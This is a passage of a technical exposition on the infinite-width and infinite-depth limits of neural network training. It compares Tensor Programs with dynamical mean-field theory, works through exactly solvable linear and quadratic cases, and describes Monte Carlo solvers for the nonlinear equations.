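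This scheme also covers updated weights, which are no longer Gaussian. An update adds an outer product such as gφᵀ/N to W. Multiplying this term by a vector v gives g times the average of φᵢvᵢ, which takes two lines, one to compute the average and one to rescale g by it. Ten steps of training can therefore be written as one list whose length does not depend on the width.

Each vector v in the list gets a random variable Z(v), which describes a typical entry of v in the limit, and each average gets a fixed limiting value. Functions and averages have simple rules. Applying a function to some vectors applies the same function to their Z's, and an average over entries becomes an expectation. The rule for a matrix has two parts:

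Z(Wv) = Ẑ(Wv) + Ż(Wv).

The Gaussian part Ẑ(Wv) is what the central limit theorem would give if the transpose of W never appeared. It has mean zero, and the covariance between Ẑ(Wv) and Ẑ(Wv′) is E[Z(v)Z(v′)]. Gaussian parts that come from different matrices are independent, and W and Wᵀ count as different matrices here. The correction is

Ż(Wv) = Σ Z(y) · E[∂Z(v)/∂Ẑ(Wᵀy)],

where the sum runs over the earlier vectors y that the list has multiplied by Wᵀ.

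Suppose y has independent standard Gaussian entries and v = Wᵀy. The derivative of v with respect to Wᵀy is 1, so Z(Wv) is Z(y) plus an independent Gaussian with variance 1, and the entries of WWᵀy have variance 2. The Z(y) term comes from the squares of the weights, as in the cavity argument. If an independent matrix replaced Wᵀ, this term would be absent and the variance would be 1.

Greg Yang had proved in earlier papers that these rules give the correct limits, a result known as the Master Theorem. For any vectors v₁, …, vₖ in the list, and any function ψ whose slope grows at most polynomially,

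(1/N) Σᵢ ψ(v₁ᵢ, …, vₖᵢ) → E[ψ(Z(v₁), …, Z(vₖ))]

with probability one as N goes to infinity. If ψ is the product of two activations, the left side is an entry of the feature kernel Φ, and if it is the product of two gradient fields, the left side is an entry of G. The network's output is also an average over neurons, so the predictions converge at every step.

### Conditioning on what the network has computed

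The proof goes through the list line by line and asks what the earlier lines reveal about W. Suppose they have already computed Wv and Wᵀy. Given those two results, as *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) explains, W has the same distribution as

M + Π W̃ Π′.

Here M is a known matrix that reproduces the two products, W̃ is an independent copy of W, and the projections Π and Π′ remove the directions y and v. The next product, Wv′, is therefore the sum of a known part, Mv′, and new Gaussian noise from W̃. The known part is a combination of Wv and y. The multiple of Wv correlates the new product with the old one, as the covariance rule requires, and the multiple of y produces the correction Ż.

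Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari used this kind of conditioning in 2011 to analyse approximate message passing, a signal-recovery algorithm. Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) uses it in an induction over the vectors of a general program.

Each product removes the randomness of W along one direction out of N, which does not affect averages over entries as N grows if the number of products stays fixed. Training on P examples for T steps uses each matrix about PT times in the forward passes and about PT times in the backward passes. If PT were comparable to N, little randomness would remain in W, and this argument would break down.

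### The same process in two notations

Let W be the matrix between hidden layers l and l+1, and let φₜ and gₜ be the activations of layer l and the gradient fields of layer l+1 at step t. The two theories correspond as follows.

| Quantity | Dynamical mean-field theory | Tensor Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian part of the forward signal | u(t) | Ẑ(Wφₜ) |
| Forward correction from reusing W | γ₀ Σ A(t, s) g(s) | Ż(Wφₜ) |
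| Gaussian part of the backward signal | r(t) | Ẑ(Wᵀgₜ) |
| Backward correction from reusing W | γ₀ Σ B(t, s) φ(h(s)) | Ż(Wᵀgₜ) |
| Feature kernel | Φ(t, s) | E[Z(φₜ)Z(φₛ)] |
| Gradient kernel | G(t, s) | E[Z(gₜ)Z(gₛ)] |
| Error signal | Δ(t) | minus the derivative of the loss |

In the correction Ż(Wφₜ), the coefficient of Z(gₛ) is E[∂Z(φₜ)/∂Ẑ(Wᵀgₛ)]. Since Ẑ(Wᵀgₛ) corresponds to r(s), this coefficient is γ₀ times the response function A. The coefficients in the backward correction match B in the same way, and the sums over past updates are the same in both theories.

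Yang and Hu work out the first correction for a network with two hidden layers and a single input number. After one step on the example x₀, the coefficient for an input x is

Δ(0) · x·x₀ · E[φ′(h(x, 1)) φ′(h(x₀, 0))].

For linear neurons both slopes are 1, so the coefficient reduces to Δ(0)·x·x₀, which equals the response function A¹ in the linear example of the previous section.

Bordelon and Pehlevan matched the two sets of equations at γ₀ = 1, for discrete training steps that each use a new example. Other values of γ₀ probably need no new proof, because γ₀ only multiplies the output and the learning rate by constants that do not depend on the width. Yang and Hu take only the width to infinity, so their theorem covers the continuous-time gradient-flow equations only if one can also justify the limit of small steps.

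### Which scalings learn features

Yang and Hu also classified the ways to scale a network with its width N. They let each layer's weight multiplier and initial weight size scale as separate powers of N, and the learning rate as another. Some choices of these powers make the activations or outputs diverge, and others leave the network's function unchanged by training. They proved that every remaining choice has an infinite-width limit in which the network either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

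PyTorch's default scaling leads to a fixed kernel. Its learning rate has to shrink like 1/N to keep the outputs finite, and in the limit the features then do not move during training. The maximal update parameterization (µP) is the only stable scaling in this family in which the updates to every layer's weights change the signals as much as possible.

The proof of this classification covers tanh and a smooth approximation of the rectifier, but the classification can fail for linear activations. For example, training only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer changes the features but leaves the kernel fixed.

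### Conditions and missing rates

Yang and Hu derive the limit for activation functions whose second derivative grows at most polynomially and losses whose derivative with respect to the prediction is continuous. Tanh and polynomials meet the condition on the activation, but the rectifier does not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The initial weights can be Gaussian with the usual variance of 1/N. Some earlier proofs for deep networks covered only initial weights with variance 1/N², and Yang and Hu note that such a network stays at its starting point during training.

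The number of training steps, the training data and the input dimension all stay fixed as the width grows. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) relaxes some of these restrictions, but only for linear networks. Proofs for random datasets whose size grows with the input dimension belong to a separate line of work, which *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews.

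The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to judge whether a width of 1,000 is enough. Yang and Hu compared their limits with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 over a few training steps, and the networks with quadratic activations approached the limit more slowly than the linear ones. They expect that a version of the theorem with explicit errors is possible and would allow the training time to grow with the width. Computing the limit exactly for a nonlinear network generally takes time exponential in the number of training steps.

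Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, prove explicit error bounds for a smaller class of programs. If the activation functions have bounded slopes, the distance between the vectors of a finite network and their Gaussian limits is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√N over the hidden layers. The programs may use a matrix repeatedly, as a recurrent network does, but never its transpose. The result therefore applies to forward passes at random initial weights and does not cover the corrections that appear during feature learning.

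### When the depth also goes to infinity

In a network with two hidden layers, ignoring the reuse of W in the backward pass can lose half of the learned signal. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, which Zihan Yao, Ruoyu Wu and Tianxiang Gao first posted in December 2025, proves that in one kind of very deep network the loss becomes negligible. The network is a residual network, in which each layer adds a small change to the signal from the layer before:

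hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + Wˡφ(hˡ⁻¹)/√(LN), for l = 1, …, L.

The factor 1/√L keeps the signal at a stable size as layers are added. Each residual block has one matrix, and training uses one example per step.

Yao, Wu and Gao compare this network with a version whose backward pass starts from an independent copy of the initial weights. At the start of training, the mean-square difference per neuron between the two networks' backward signals is of order 1/N, and the bound does not grow with depth. After one update, a difference remains even at infinite width because of the feedback that A and B describe.

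A signal going around the loop travels back through Wˡ with a factor 1/√L, changes the layer below through a weight update with a factor 1/L, and returns through Wˡ with another factor 1/√L. The difference is therefore a correction of order 1/L² per layer, while the direct effect of learning is of order 1/L per layer. Ignoring constant factors, the direct effects in a network with 100 layers add up to order 1 and the corrections to about 0.01.

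Dropping the corrections leaves a system that the three authors call neural feature dynamics. It replaces the layer number by a continuous depth s between 0 and 1. For an effective learning rate η, the forward signal hₖ and backward signal gₖ at training step k obey

dhₖ = η Σ Δᵢ Φᵢₖ gᵢ ds + dUₖ

dgₖ = φ′(hₖ) (η Σ Δᵢ Gᵢₖ φ(hᵢ) ds + dRₖ),

with both sums over earlier steps i. The first equation runs from input to output and the second from output to input. The kernels Φᵢₖ and Gᵢₖ are averages of φ(hᵢ)φ(hₖ) and gᵢgₖ at depth s. They also set the covariances of the two noises U and R, which are independent of each other. These equations resemble the mean-field equations of the previous section without A and B, and the kernels still change during training.

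Yao, Wu and Gao prove that the outputs of the finite network converge to those of this system when the width goes to infinity first and the depth second. The squared distance between the signals in a network of depth L and their limits is at most of order 1/L. The squared total of the dropped corrections is of order 1/L², so most of the error bound comes from treating a finite stack of layers as a continuum.

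The theorem holds for a fixed number of steps and requires activation functions whose values and slopes change at a bounded rate. It also assumes that the limiting system has a solution and that its kernel matrices over training steps stay safely invertible. The invertibility assumption would fail if the network processed the same example twice without changing in between, because two rows of the matrix would then be equal. In training runs on the CIFAR-10 image set, the smallest eigenvalues stayed positive, though they came close to zero at width 512. No one has yet proved that solutions exist, and the theorem does not cover blocks with several layers, transformers or adaptive optimizers.

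In residual networks whose blocks each have their own hidden layer, depth can substitute for width. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) proves that, with L blocks, M hidden neurons per block and a signal of fixed dimension D, the error after a fixed number of training steps is of order 1/L + √D/√(LM). The second term depends on the total number of hidden neurons, LM, so a network of narrow blocks still approaches the infinite-width limit if it has enough of them. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) gives a related bound that also includes the error from a finite signal dimension.

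### Derivation and proof compared

The path integral produces the equations for any γ₀, in continuous or discrete time, and in a form that one can try to solve directly for the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan also treat exp(N·S) as a probability density for the kernels, which suggests that the kernels of a finite network have Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/√N around the stationary point. The Master Theorem does not cover these fluctuations, but it proves that the limit exists and that the corrections for weight reuse have the right form, for smooth activations and a fixed number of discrete steps. Since the path integral and the theorem agree under those conditions, the mean-field equations are proved in that setting. For gradient flow, rectifiers and training times that grow with the width, the equations still rest on the heuristic path-integral argument and on comparisons with trained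 networks.

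## Settings in which the equations can be solved without sampling

Solving the mean-field equations usually means drawing many random histories of a neuron's preactivation h and pre-gradient z. This is unnecessary if h and z depend linearly on the Gaussian drives u and r. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so h and z are then jointly Gaussian across all inputs and times, and their covariances determine their distribution. The weights may depend on the kernels in any way, because the kernels are not random at infinite width. The mean-field equations therefore reduce to equations for the covariances alone, which can be solved with ordinary algebra or by stepping forward in time.

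The terms g = φ′(h)z in the equation for h and φ(h) in the equation for z make the full equations nonlinear. Both terms drop out when γ₀ = 0, and both are linear when φ(h) = h. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) point out in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* that, for general nonlinear activations, the fields stay Gaussian throughout training only in the lazy limit.

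Linearity is sufficient for solving the equations without sampling, but not necessary. The earlier example with rectifier neurons and a single training input could be solved by hand, even though its fields were non-Gaussian because some neurons switched off during training. With several training inputs, a neuron can switch off for one input while staying on for another, at a time that depends on its random starting point. The averages then generally have no simple formula.

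### Lazy training

With γ₀ = 0, h equals u and z equals r, and neither changes during training. The kernels follow from one pass through the layers:

Φˡ(x, x′) = ⟨φ(u) φ(u′)⟩ and Gˡ(x, x′) = Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) ⟨φ′(u) φ′(u′)⟩,

where u and u′ are the drives for the inputs x and x′, with covariance Φˡ⁻¹. Each average is an integral over two Gaussian variables, which a computer can evaluate on a grid for any reasonable activation function. For the rectifier there is an exact formula. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and u′, and both have variance 1, then

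⟨φ(u) φ(u′)⟩ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) and ⟨φ′(u) φ′(u′)⟩ = (π − θ)/(2π).

For a network with one hidden layer and two orthogonal training inputs, each with x·x/D = 1, the neural tangent kernel K is 1 between an input and itself and 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 between the two inputs. The value between the two inputs comes entirely from the feature kernel. For squared error, the errors obey dΔ/dt = −KΔ with a constant matrix K, so Δ(t) = exp(−Kt)y, where y is the vector of targets. The eigenvalues of K are 1.16 and 0.84, so the sum of the two errors decays as exp(−1.16t) and their difference as exp(−0.84t). The network therefore learns the average of the two targets slightly faster than their difference, and this preference is fixed before training starts.

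### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has φ(h) = h in every layer. Its output is linear in the input but depends on a product of weight matrices, so the loss is not convex in the weights and the training dynamics are nonlinear. The fields stay Gaussian even when the features change.

Since φ′ = 1, the gradient field g equals z, and it is the same for every input. One can therefore collect the values of hˡ at all training inputs and times in a vector of length PT, for P examples and T time steps, and the values of gˡ in a vector of length T. The equations for layer l become

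hˡ = uˡ + γ₀ Cˡ gˡ and gˡ = rˡ + γ₀ Dˡ hˡ,

where the matrices C and D contain the kernels and the errors:

Cˡ(x; t, s) = Aˡ⁻¹(x; t, s) + Σ Δ(x′, s) Hˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s)

Dˡ(x′; t, s) = Bˡ(x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Gˡ⁺¹(t, s).

H is the feature kernel of the linear network, ⟨h h⟩, and the response functions A and B lose one input label because the gradient field has none. All entries with s at or after t are zero. Substituting each equation into the other expresses h and g through the drives:

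hˡ = M (uˡ + γ₀ Cˡ rˡ), with M = (I − γ₀² Cˡ Dˡ)⁻¹

gˡ = M′ (rˡ + γ₀ Dˡ uˡ), with M′ = (I − γ₀² Dˡ Cˡ)⁻¹.

The inverse M is the sum I + γ₀²CD + (γ₀²CD)² + …, where each factor CD carries a signal from a preactivation to a later gradient field and then to a still later preactivation. At most about T/2 of these round trips fit in T discrete steps, so the sum has finitely many nonzero terms and the inverse always exists.

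The drives u and r are independent, with covariances Hˡ⁻¹ and Gˡ⁺¹. Multiplying each solution by its own transpose and averaging gives the kernels:

Hˡ = M (Hˡ⁻¹ + γ₀² Cˡ Gˡ⁺¹ Cˡᵀ) Mᵀ

Gˡ = M′ (Gˡ⁺¹ + γ₀² Dˡ Hˡ⁻¹ Dˡᵀ) M′ᵀ

Aˡ = M Cˡ and Bˡ⁻¹ = M′ Dˡ.

No average over random histories is left. H is a PT × PT matrix, and G needs only T × T entries. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the system by iteration, starting from a guess for the kernels. In each round they compute K and the errors from the current kernels, build C and D, and update H and G with the equations above. The iteration usually converges in five to ten rounds.

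One training step can be computed from covariances alone. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, one training input with x·x/D = 1 and target 1, γ₀ = 2 and a step size of 0.2. The output starts at zero, so the error is 1. In the first layer, the step changes the preactivation from u¹ to u¹ + 0.4r¹(0). Both u¹ and r¹(0) have variance 1, so H¹ grows from 1 to 1.16. In the second layer, C² has two equal parts, 0.2 from the response function A¹ and 0.2 from the direct effect of the update. The new preactivation is u²(1) + 0.8r², and u²(1) has variance 1.16, so H² grows to 1.16 + 0.64 = 1.80. The output after the step is ⟨g²h²⟩/γ₀ = 0.6. Without A¹, H² would be 1.32 and the output 0.4, so most of the change in the second layer's kernel depends on the reuse of the weights in the backward pass.

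Exact solutions for deep linear networks go back to 2013, but they came with restrictions. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, the earlier methods required uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that are balanced between adjacent layers. The matrix equations above hold for random starting weights and for any inputs and targets. (The same 2025 paper derives closed equations for linear networks on random data, where the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together.)

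Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the equations for networks of different depths and found that the feature kernels of deeper networks move further from their initial values at the same γ₀. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the kernels change only along the direction of the targets, so tracking that direction is enough. The matrices are then T × T for any number of examples.

### One hidden layer and one equation

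With one hidden layer, kernels at equal times are sufficient. Write h for the vector of a neuron's preactivations on the P training inputs, Δ for the vector of errors and Φ⁰ for the matrix of input similarities x·x′/D. Each neuron follows

dh/dt = γ₀ g Φ⁰Δ and dg/dt = γ₀ Δ·h.

The vector of predictions is f = ⟨g h⟩/γ₀, because g is the neuron's output weight. The average ⟨g h⟩ is also what appears when one differentiates H = ⟨h hᵀ⟩ and G = ⟨g²⟩, so the equations close. With f = y − Δ for squared error,

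dH/dt = γ₀² (Φ⁰Δ fᵀ + f ΔᵀΦ⁰)

dG/dt = 2γ₀² f·Δ

dΔ/dt = −(H + GΦ⁰)Δ.

These equations hold for any fixed dataset. For 100 training examples they involve 5,151 separate numbers, which a laptop can easily step forward in time.

Now suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, so that Φ⁰ is the identity matrix. This requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. The error vector then always points along the target vector y, and only its length changes. From here on, Δ, y and f stand for the lengths of the three vectors. The kernel H also changes only along the target direction, and its value there, H_y, starts at 1, like G, and grows at the same rate as G. The two therefore stay equal, and

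dH_y/dt = 2γ₀²Δ(y − Δ) and dΔ/dt = −2H_yΔ.

Together these imply that H_y² − γ₀²(y − Δ)² does not change during training. The single-neuron picture makes the reason clear. Along the target direction, h and g follow the equations of the earlier rectifier example for a neuron that is on, so h = h₀ cosh τ + g₀ sinh τ, and g is the same with h₀ and g₀ exchanged. Here τ is γ₀ times the error accumulated so far. Averaging over the two starting values gives H_y = cosh 2τ and γ₀f = sinh 2τ, and the conserved quantity is cosh² − sinh² = 1. Solving for H_y leaves one equation:

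dΔ/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) Δ, starting at Δ = y.

The training time can be written as an integral over the output,

2t = ∫₀ᶠ ds / ((y − s) √(1 + γ₀²s²)),

and Bordelon and Pehlevan express it through inverse hyperbolic tangents. For y = 1 it gives the following values.

| γ₀ | Time until the error is one half | Time until the error is one tenth | Final kernel along the target direction |
|---|---|---|---|
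| 0 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 10.05 |

All four networks start learning at the same speed, and feature learning speeds up training later. At γ₀ = 1, halving the error takes almost as long as in the lazy case, and most of the time saved comes after that, when the kernel has grown.

The shape of the learning curve also depends on γ₀. For γ₀ = 0 the error decays exponentially. For large γ₀ the kernel is about γ₀f, so f changes at a rate of about 2γ₀f(y − f). The result is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped because learning is slow when f is near 0 or y and fastest in between.

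Differentiating the equation for f shows that the output speeds up during training only if γ₀y exceeds 2√2, or about 2.8. Below that value, learning is faster than in the lazy limit but slows down throughout training, as an exponential curve does. At γ₀ = 3, just above the threshold, the output rises at a nearly constant speed until it has covered a third of the distance to its target. At γ₀ = 10, the speed rises from 2 at the start to about 5.1 near the halfway point.

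The logistic formula predicts that a network with f = 0 never starts to learn, since the learning speed is proportional to f. Under the exact equation it can start learning, because the 1 under the square root keeps the kernel from falling below its initial value. Earlier work on linear networks obtained logistic curves by starting from very small weights, and Bordelon and Pehlevan recover them as the limit of large γ₀.

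At the end of training, the full feature kernel is the identity matrix plus a single term:

H = I + (√(1 + γ₀²y²) − 1) ŷŷᵀ,

where ŷ is the target vector scaled to length 1. Take two uncorrelated inputs that both have the target 0.71, so that y is about 1. With γ₀ = 3, the kernel between them grows from 0 to 1.08, and the kernel of each with itself grows from 1 to 2.08. If the targets are 0.71 and −0.71, the kernel between the inputs ends at −1.08 instead. The hidden layer comes to represent inputs with the same target similarly even though the inputs themselves have nothing in common. The class blocks in the kernels of nonlinear networks have the same structure, and here it follows from a formula.

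### Quadratic neurons with fixed output weights

A nonlinear network can also satisfy the criterion. Take one hidden layer with φ(h) = h²/2, and give each neuron an output weight a that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and never changes. Only the first-layer weights learn. The slope of φ at h is h itself, so the gradient field is g = ah and the preactivations obey

dh(x, t)/dt = γ₀ a Σ Δ(x′, t) (x·x′/D) h(x′, t),

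with the sum over training examples. This equation is linear in h. Among the neurons with a = +1, the preactivations start out Gaussian and stay Gaussian, and the same holds among those with a = −1. The two groups have different covariances, S₊ and S₋, so the distribution over the whole layer is a mixture of two Gaussians.

Differentiating the covariances gives

dS±(x, x′)/dt = ±γ₀ Σ Δ(x″, t) [(x·x″/D) S±(x″, x′) + (x′·x″/D) S±(x, x″)],

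where the sum now runs over the training examples x″. The output is the average of ah²/2 divided by γ₀, and therefore

f(x, t) = (S₊(x, x) − S₋(x, x))/(4γ₀).

For squared error, Δ = y − f, so the equations for S₊ and S₋ form a closed system. The feature kernel Φ does not affect the dynamics because the output weights are not trained. It can still be computed from the covariances, using the standard Gaussian formula ⟨h²h′²⟩ = S(x, x)S(x′, x′) + 2S(x, x′)² within each group.

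For a single training input with x·x/D = 1, the equations reduce to

df/dt = √(1 + 4γ₀²f²) (y − f).

Apart from constants, this is the equation of the linear network with uncorrelated inputs. With γ₀ = 1 and a target of 1, the network fits the example by changing the variances of two groups of neurons. Training raises the variance to 4.24 for neurons with positive output weights and lowers it to 0.24 for those with negative output weights. Unlike a linear network's predictions, this network's predictions are quadratic in the input.

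The weights obey a similar closed equation that holds at any width. Each neuron's first-layer weight vector w changes at a rate linear in w, so the average of wwᵀ over each group, a D × D matrix, follows its own differential equation. Width affects only the starting value of this matrix, which is exactly the identity at infinite width. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, use the same kind of matrix for a quadratic network whose output weights are all equal. They let the input dimension grow in proportion to the width and draw the data at random. The matrix then grows with the dimension, and their equations for training still contain high-dimensional objects. They believe that no reduction to low-dimensional equations can track the relevant averages. The simplicity of the example above therefore depends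 on holding the dataset and its dimension fixed.

Training the output weights destroys the linearity. For a single input with x·x/D = 1, the equations become

dh/dt = γ₀Δzh and dz/dt = γ₀Δh²/2.

After a short time, h is approximately u(1 + εr), where ε is γ₀ times the accumulated error. This is a Gaussian plus a product of two Gaussians, and its tails are heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance. The equations for the averages also do not close, because the rate of change of ⟨h²⟩ depends on ⟨zh²⟩, whose rate of change depends on ⟨h⁴⟩ and ⟨z²h²⟩. Each further equation brings in higher-order averages.

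The quadratic example works because the only random quantity that multiplies h is the sign a, which is constant. Gated linear networks use the same idea, multiplying each neuron's preactivation by a gate whose value depends on the input through fixed random weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan note in their paper on learning rules that all fields are Gaussian conditional on the gates. If each gate is either on or off, a neuron has at most 2ᴾ gate patterns over P training inputs, so one can sum over the patterns exactly when P is small but has to sample them when P is large. In a simulation with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, ten random inputs and γ₀ = 2, the gated network's preactivations were approximately Gaussian after training, while those of an ordinary rectifier network were not.

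### Cost and scope

Closed equations avoid sampling error and the work of simulating many neurons, but solving them can still take a lot of computation. For a deep linear network, the PT × PT matrices are as large as those of a nonlinear network, and each iteration has to invert or multiply them. Closed equations also rarely have an explicit solution. The deep linear equations need iteration, and the one-hidden-layer equations for general data need numerical integration. Even the single equation for uncorrelated inputs gives the output only implicitly, through the time at which it reaches a given level.

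The more serious limitation is that a linear network of any depth computes a linear function of its input. Suppose the inputs 1 and −1 both have the target 1. A linear network without bias terms has f(−1) = −f(1), so it cannot fit both points. The infinitely wide network starts at f = 0, where the two errors push its weights in opposite directions and cancel, so it stays there for any γ₀. A rectifier network can fit both points because different neurons respond to each, and the quadratic network can because it gives the same output for both.

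When training reaches zero error, feature learning does not affect which linear function these networks learn. Let f(x) = β·x, and suppose that the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, so that many vectors β fit the data. Rotating or reflecting the input space does not change the distribution of the initial weights. At infinite width β is not random, so any rotation or reflection that leaves the training inputs in place also leaves β in place, and β must be a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits the targets, so every γ₀ and every depth leads to the same predictions as a lazy linear network. Deep linear networks with fixed data can therefore be used to study how feature learning changes the speed of training, the order in which the network learns and the final kernels, but not whether it improves generalization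 after complete training.

Gaussian fields also rule out the specialization of neurons that appears in nonlinear networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a rectifier network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons at several values of γ₀ and compared the final distributions of its preactivations. The distribution was close to Gaussian for small γ₀, but for large γ₀ it was asymmetric and had heavy tails, so a minority of neurons responded far more strongly than the rest and covariances alone cannot describe the distribution.

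## Solving the nonlinear equations by Monte Carlo sampling

Feature learning in nonlinear networks produces skewed, heavy-tailed fields, so the equations cannot be solved in terms of covariances alone. For example, the kernel entry Φ(x, x) of a rectifier layer is the average of φ(h)². With the mean of h fixed at 0 and its variance at 1, this average still depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 0.5 for a Gaussian, 0.74 for an exponential distribution shifted to mean 0, which has a long tail of positive values, and 0.26 for the mirror image of that exponential.

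Computing the averages exactly would mean integrating over all the random drives. With P training examples and T time steps, each layer has PT values of u and PT values of r. For 10 examples and 100 steps, that makes 2,000 variables per layer, and a grid with ten values per variable would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ points. Yang and Hu's exact evaluation is similarly limited because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of training steps. The error of a Monte Carlo average depends only on the number of samples and how widely the averaged quantity varies, regardless of the number of variables. Bordelon and Pehlevan could therefore solve the equations for deep nonlinear networks in a time that grows only polynomially with P and T.

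### The alternating algorithm

Typical neurons are easy to draw once the kernels are known, and the kernels are easy to compute from typical neurons, so Bordelon and Pehlevan's algorithm alternates between the two. It starts from the input similarities Φ⁰, the targets, a number of samples S, a mixing weight β and a guess for Φ, G, A and B in every layer. A natural guess is the lazy solution, in which Φ and G keep their initial values and A and B are zero. Each round has six steps.

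1. Compute the neural tangent kernel from the current Φ and G at equal times, and solve the equation for the predictions. This gives the errors Δ(x, t) for the whole training run.
2. In each layer l, draw S histories of uˡ with covariance Φˡ⁻¹ and S histories of rˡ with covariance Gˡ⁺¹.
3. For each pair of histories, solve the single-neuron equations for h and z from the first time step to the last.
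4. Average φ(h)φ(h) and g g over the S samples to get new estimates of Φ and G.
5. Differentiate φ(h) with respect to r, and g with respect to u, along each sample. The averages, divided by γ₀, are new estimates of A and B.
6. Replace each kernel by a mixture of old and new, for example Φ ← (1 − β)Φ + βΦ_new.

The rounds continue until the kernels stop changing.

To draw a history with a given covariance, one factorizes the covariance matrix as MMᵀ, where M has zeros above the diagonal, and multiplies M by a vector ε of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For two times with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, this gives u(1) = ε₁ and u(2) = 0.8ε₁ + 0.6ε₂. Step 3 is simple because the integrals in the equations for h and z contain only earlier times, so each new value can be computed from stored ones.

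Step 5 takes the most work. A nudge to r(x′, s) changes the gradient field of that sample at time s, which changes its later preactivations. To lowest order in γ₀,

δh(x, t)/δr(x′, s) ≈ γ₀ (A(x, x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Φ(x, x′; t, s)) φ′(h(x′, s)),

where A and Φ belong to the layer below. For larger γ₀, the changed preactivations alter later gradient fields, and so on. On a time grid, all these effects together satisfy a system of linear equations with a triangular PT × PT matrix, which is different for every sample.

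The rectifier makes this step harder because its gradient field jumps when a neuron switches on or off. A tiny perturbation almost never pushes a particular sample across the threshold, so differentiating individual samples misses the jumps. But the few neurons that do cross change the average over all neurons by as much as the smooth effects do. Bordelon and Pehlevan assume a smooth activation function. Their solved examples with several nonlinear hidden layers use tanh, and their rectifier example has one hidden layer, in which case A and B vanish.

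One could instead use Stein's lemma to compute A without differentiating, from the correlation between φ(h) and r and the inverse of the covariance of r. This takes less computation per sample, but it magnifies sampling noise when the covariance matrix is nearly singular, which is common because the drives barely change from one time step to the next.

### Three rounds by hand

The earlier example with rectifier neurons and the single input x = 1 shows how the rounds correct one another. Its averages over neurons have an exact formula in τ, the error accumulated so far, so we can follow the iteration (here with β = 1) without sampling noise.

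The first guess is the lazy kernel, K = 1 at all times. The error then decays as e⁻ᵗ, and τ ends at 1. Neurons that follow the equations up to τ = 1 have K = 3.41. In the second round, this larger kernel makes the error shrink faster, so less error accumulates and the neurons move less.

| Round | Final K used for the predictions | Accumulated error τ | Final K from the new neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
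| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 3.41 | 0.74 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The exact solution has τ = 0.76 and K = 2.16, so three rounds suffice to this precision.

Deeper networks take longer, partly because each layer uses its neighbours' kernels from the round before. A change in the first layer's kernel therefore reaches the third layer two rounds later. Bordelon and Pehlevan report that their solver usually converges in about 15 rounds for a network with three hidden layers.

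Every quantity in discrete time follows from earlier ones, so the solution that the rounds approach is unique. *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (2020) makes the same point for a simpler model solved by a similar iteration. This ordering also means that, with β = 1 and exact averages, each round settles at least one more stage of the forward and backward passes, so the iteration must reach the solution within about 2LT rounds. For three hidden layers and 100 time steps this bound is 600 rounds, so 15 rounds is far fewer than the argument guarantees. Bordelon and Pehlevan, in their paper on learning rules, leave a convergence proof for the sampled version to future work.

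### Mixing old and new estimates

Bordelon and Pehlevan set β to 0.6 in their experiments with deep networks. One reason for keeping part of the old estimate is that a kernel estimated from S samples has limited rank. The estimate

Φ_new = (1/S) Σₙ φ(hₙ)φ(hₙ)ᵀ

is a sum of S matrices, each built from a single vector of length PT, so it has at most S nonzero eigenvalues. With 10 examples, 100 time steps and 200 samples, Φ_new is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with at least 800 zero eigenvalues. If β = 1, the next round draws u from this matrix, and every history of u is then a combination of the 200 histories of φ(h) from the round before. In the other 800 directions the drives do not vary at all.

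With β = 0.6, the kernel is a weighted sum of all the estimates so far. The latest has weight 0.6, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.096. Each round uses new samples and can raise the rank by up to 200, so the matrix in the example can have full rank after five rounds. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, the solver then gives accurate results with a smaller S than it needs at β = 1.

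Mixing also reduces the noise. When the kernels have nearly settled, averaging over successive rounds multiplies the variance of the estimate by β/(2 − β), ignoring the noise that passes from one round to the next. For β = 0.6 the factor is 0.43, equivalent to drawing 2.3 times as many samples per round. A smaller β averages over more rounds but also retains the initial guess for longer. The weight of the guess falls to one percent after five rounds at β = 0.6 and after 44 rounds at β = 0.1.

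### Stepping forward in time

One can also build the solution in a single pass through time, because the kernels at each time depend only on earlier times and on layers already computed. At each new time step, the solver extends u in the first layer by one value for every sample, computes the new h, and averages the products of the new φ(h) and its stored past values over the samples. This gives the new row of Φ, which determines the distribution of the next value of u in the second layer. After the last layer, a backward pass does the same for r, z and G, and the new kernels give the errors for the next step.

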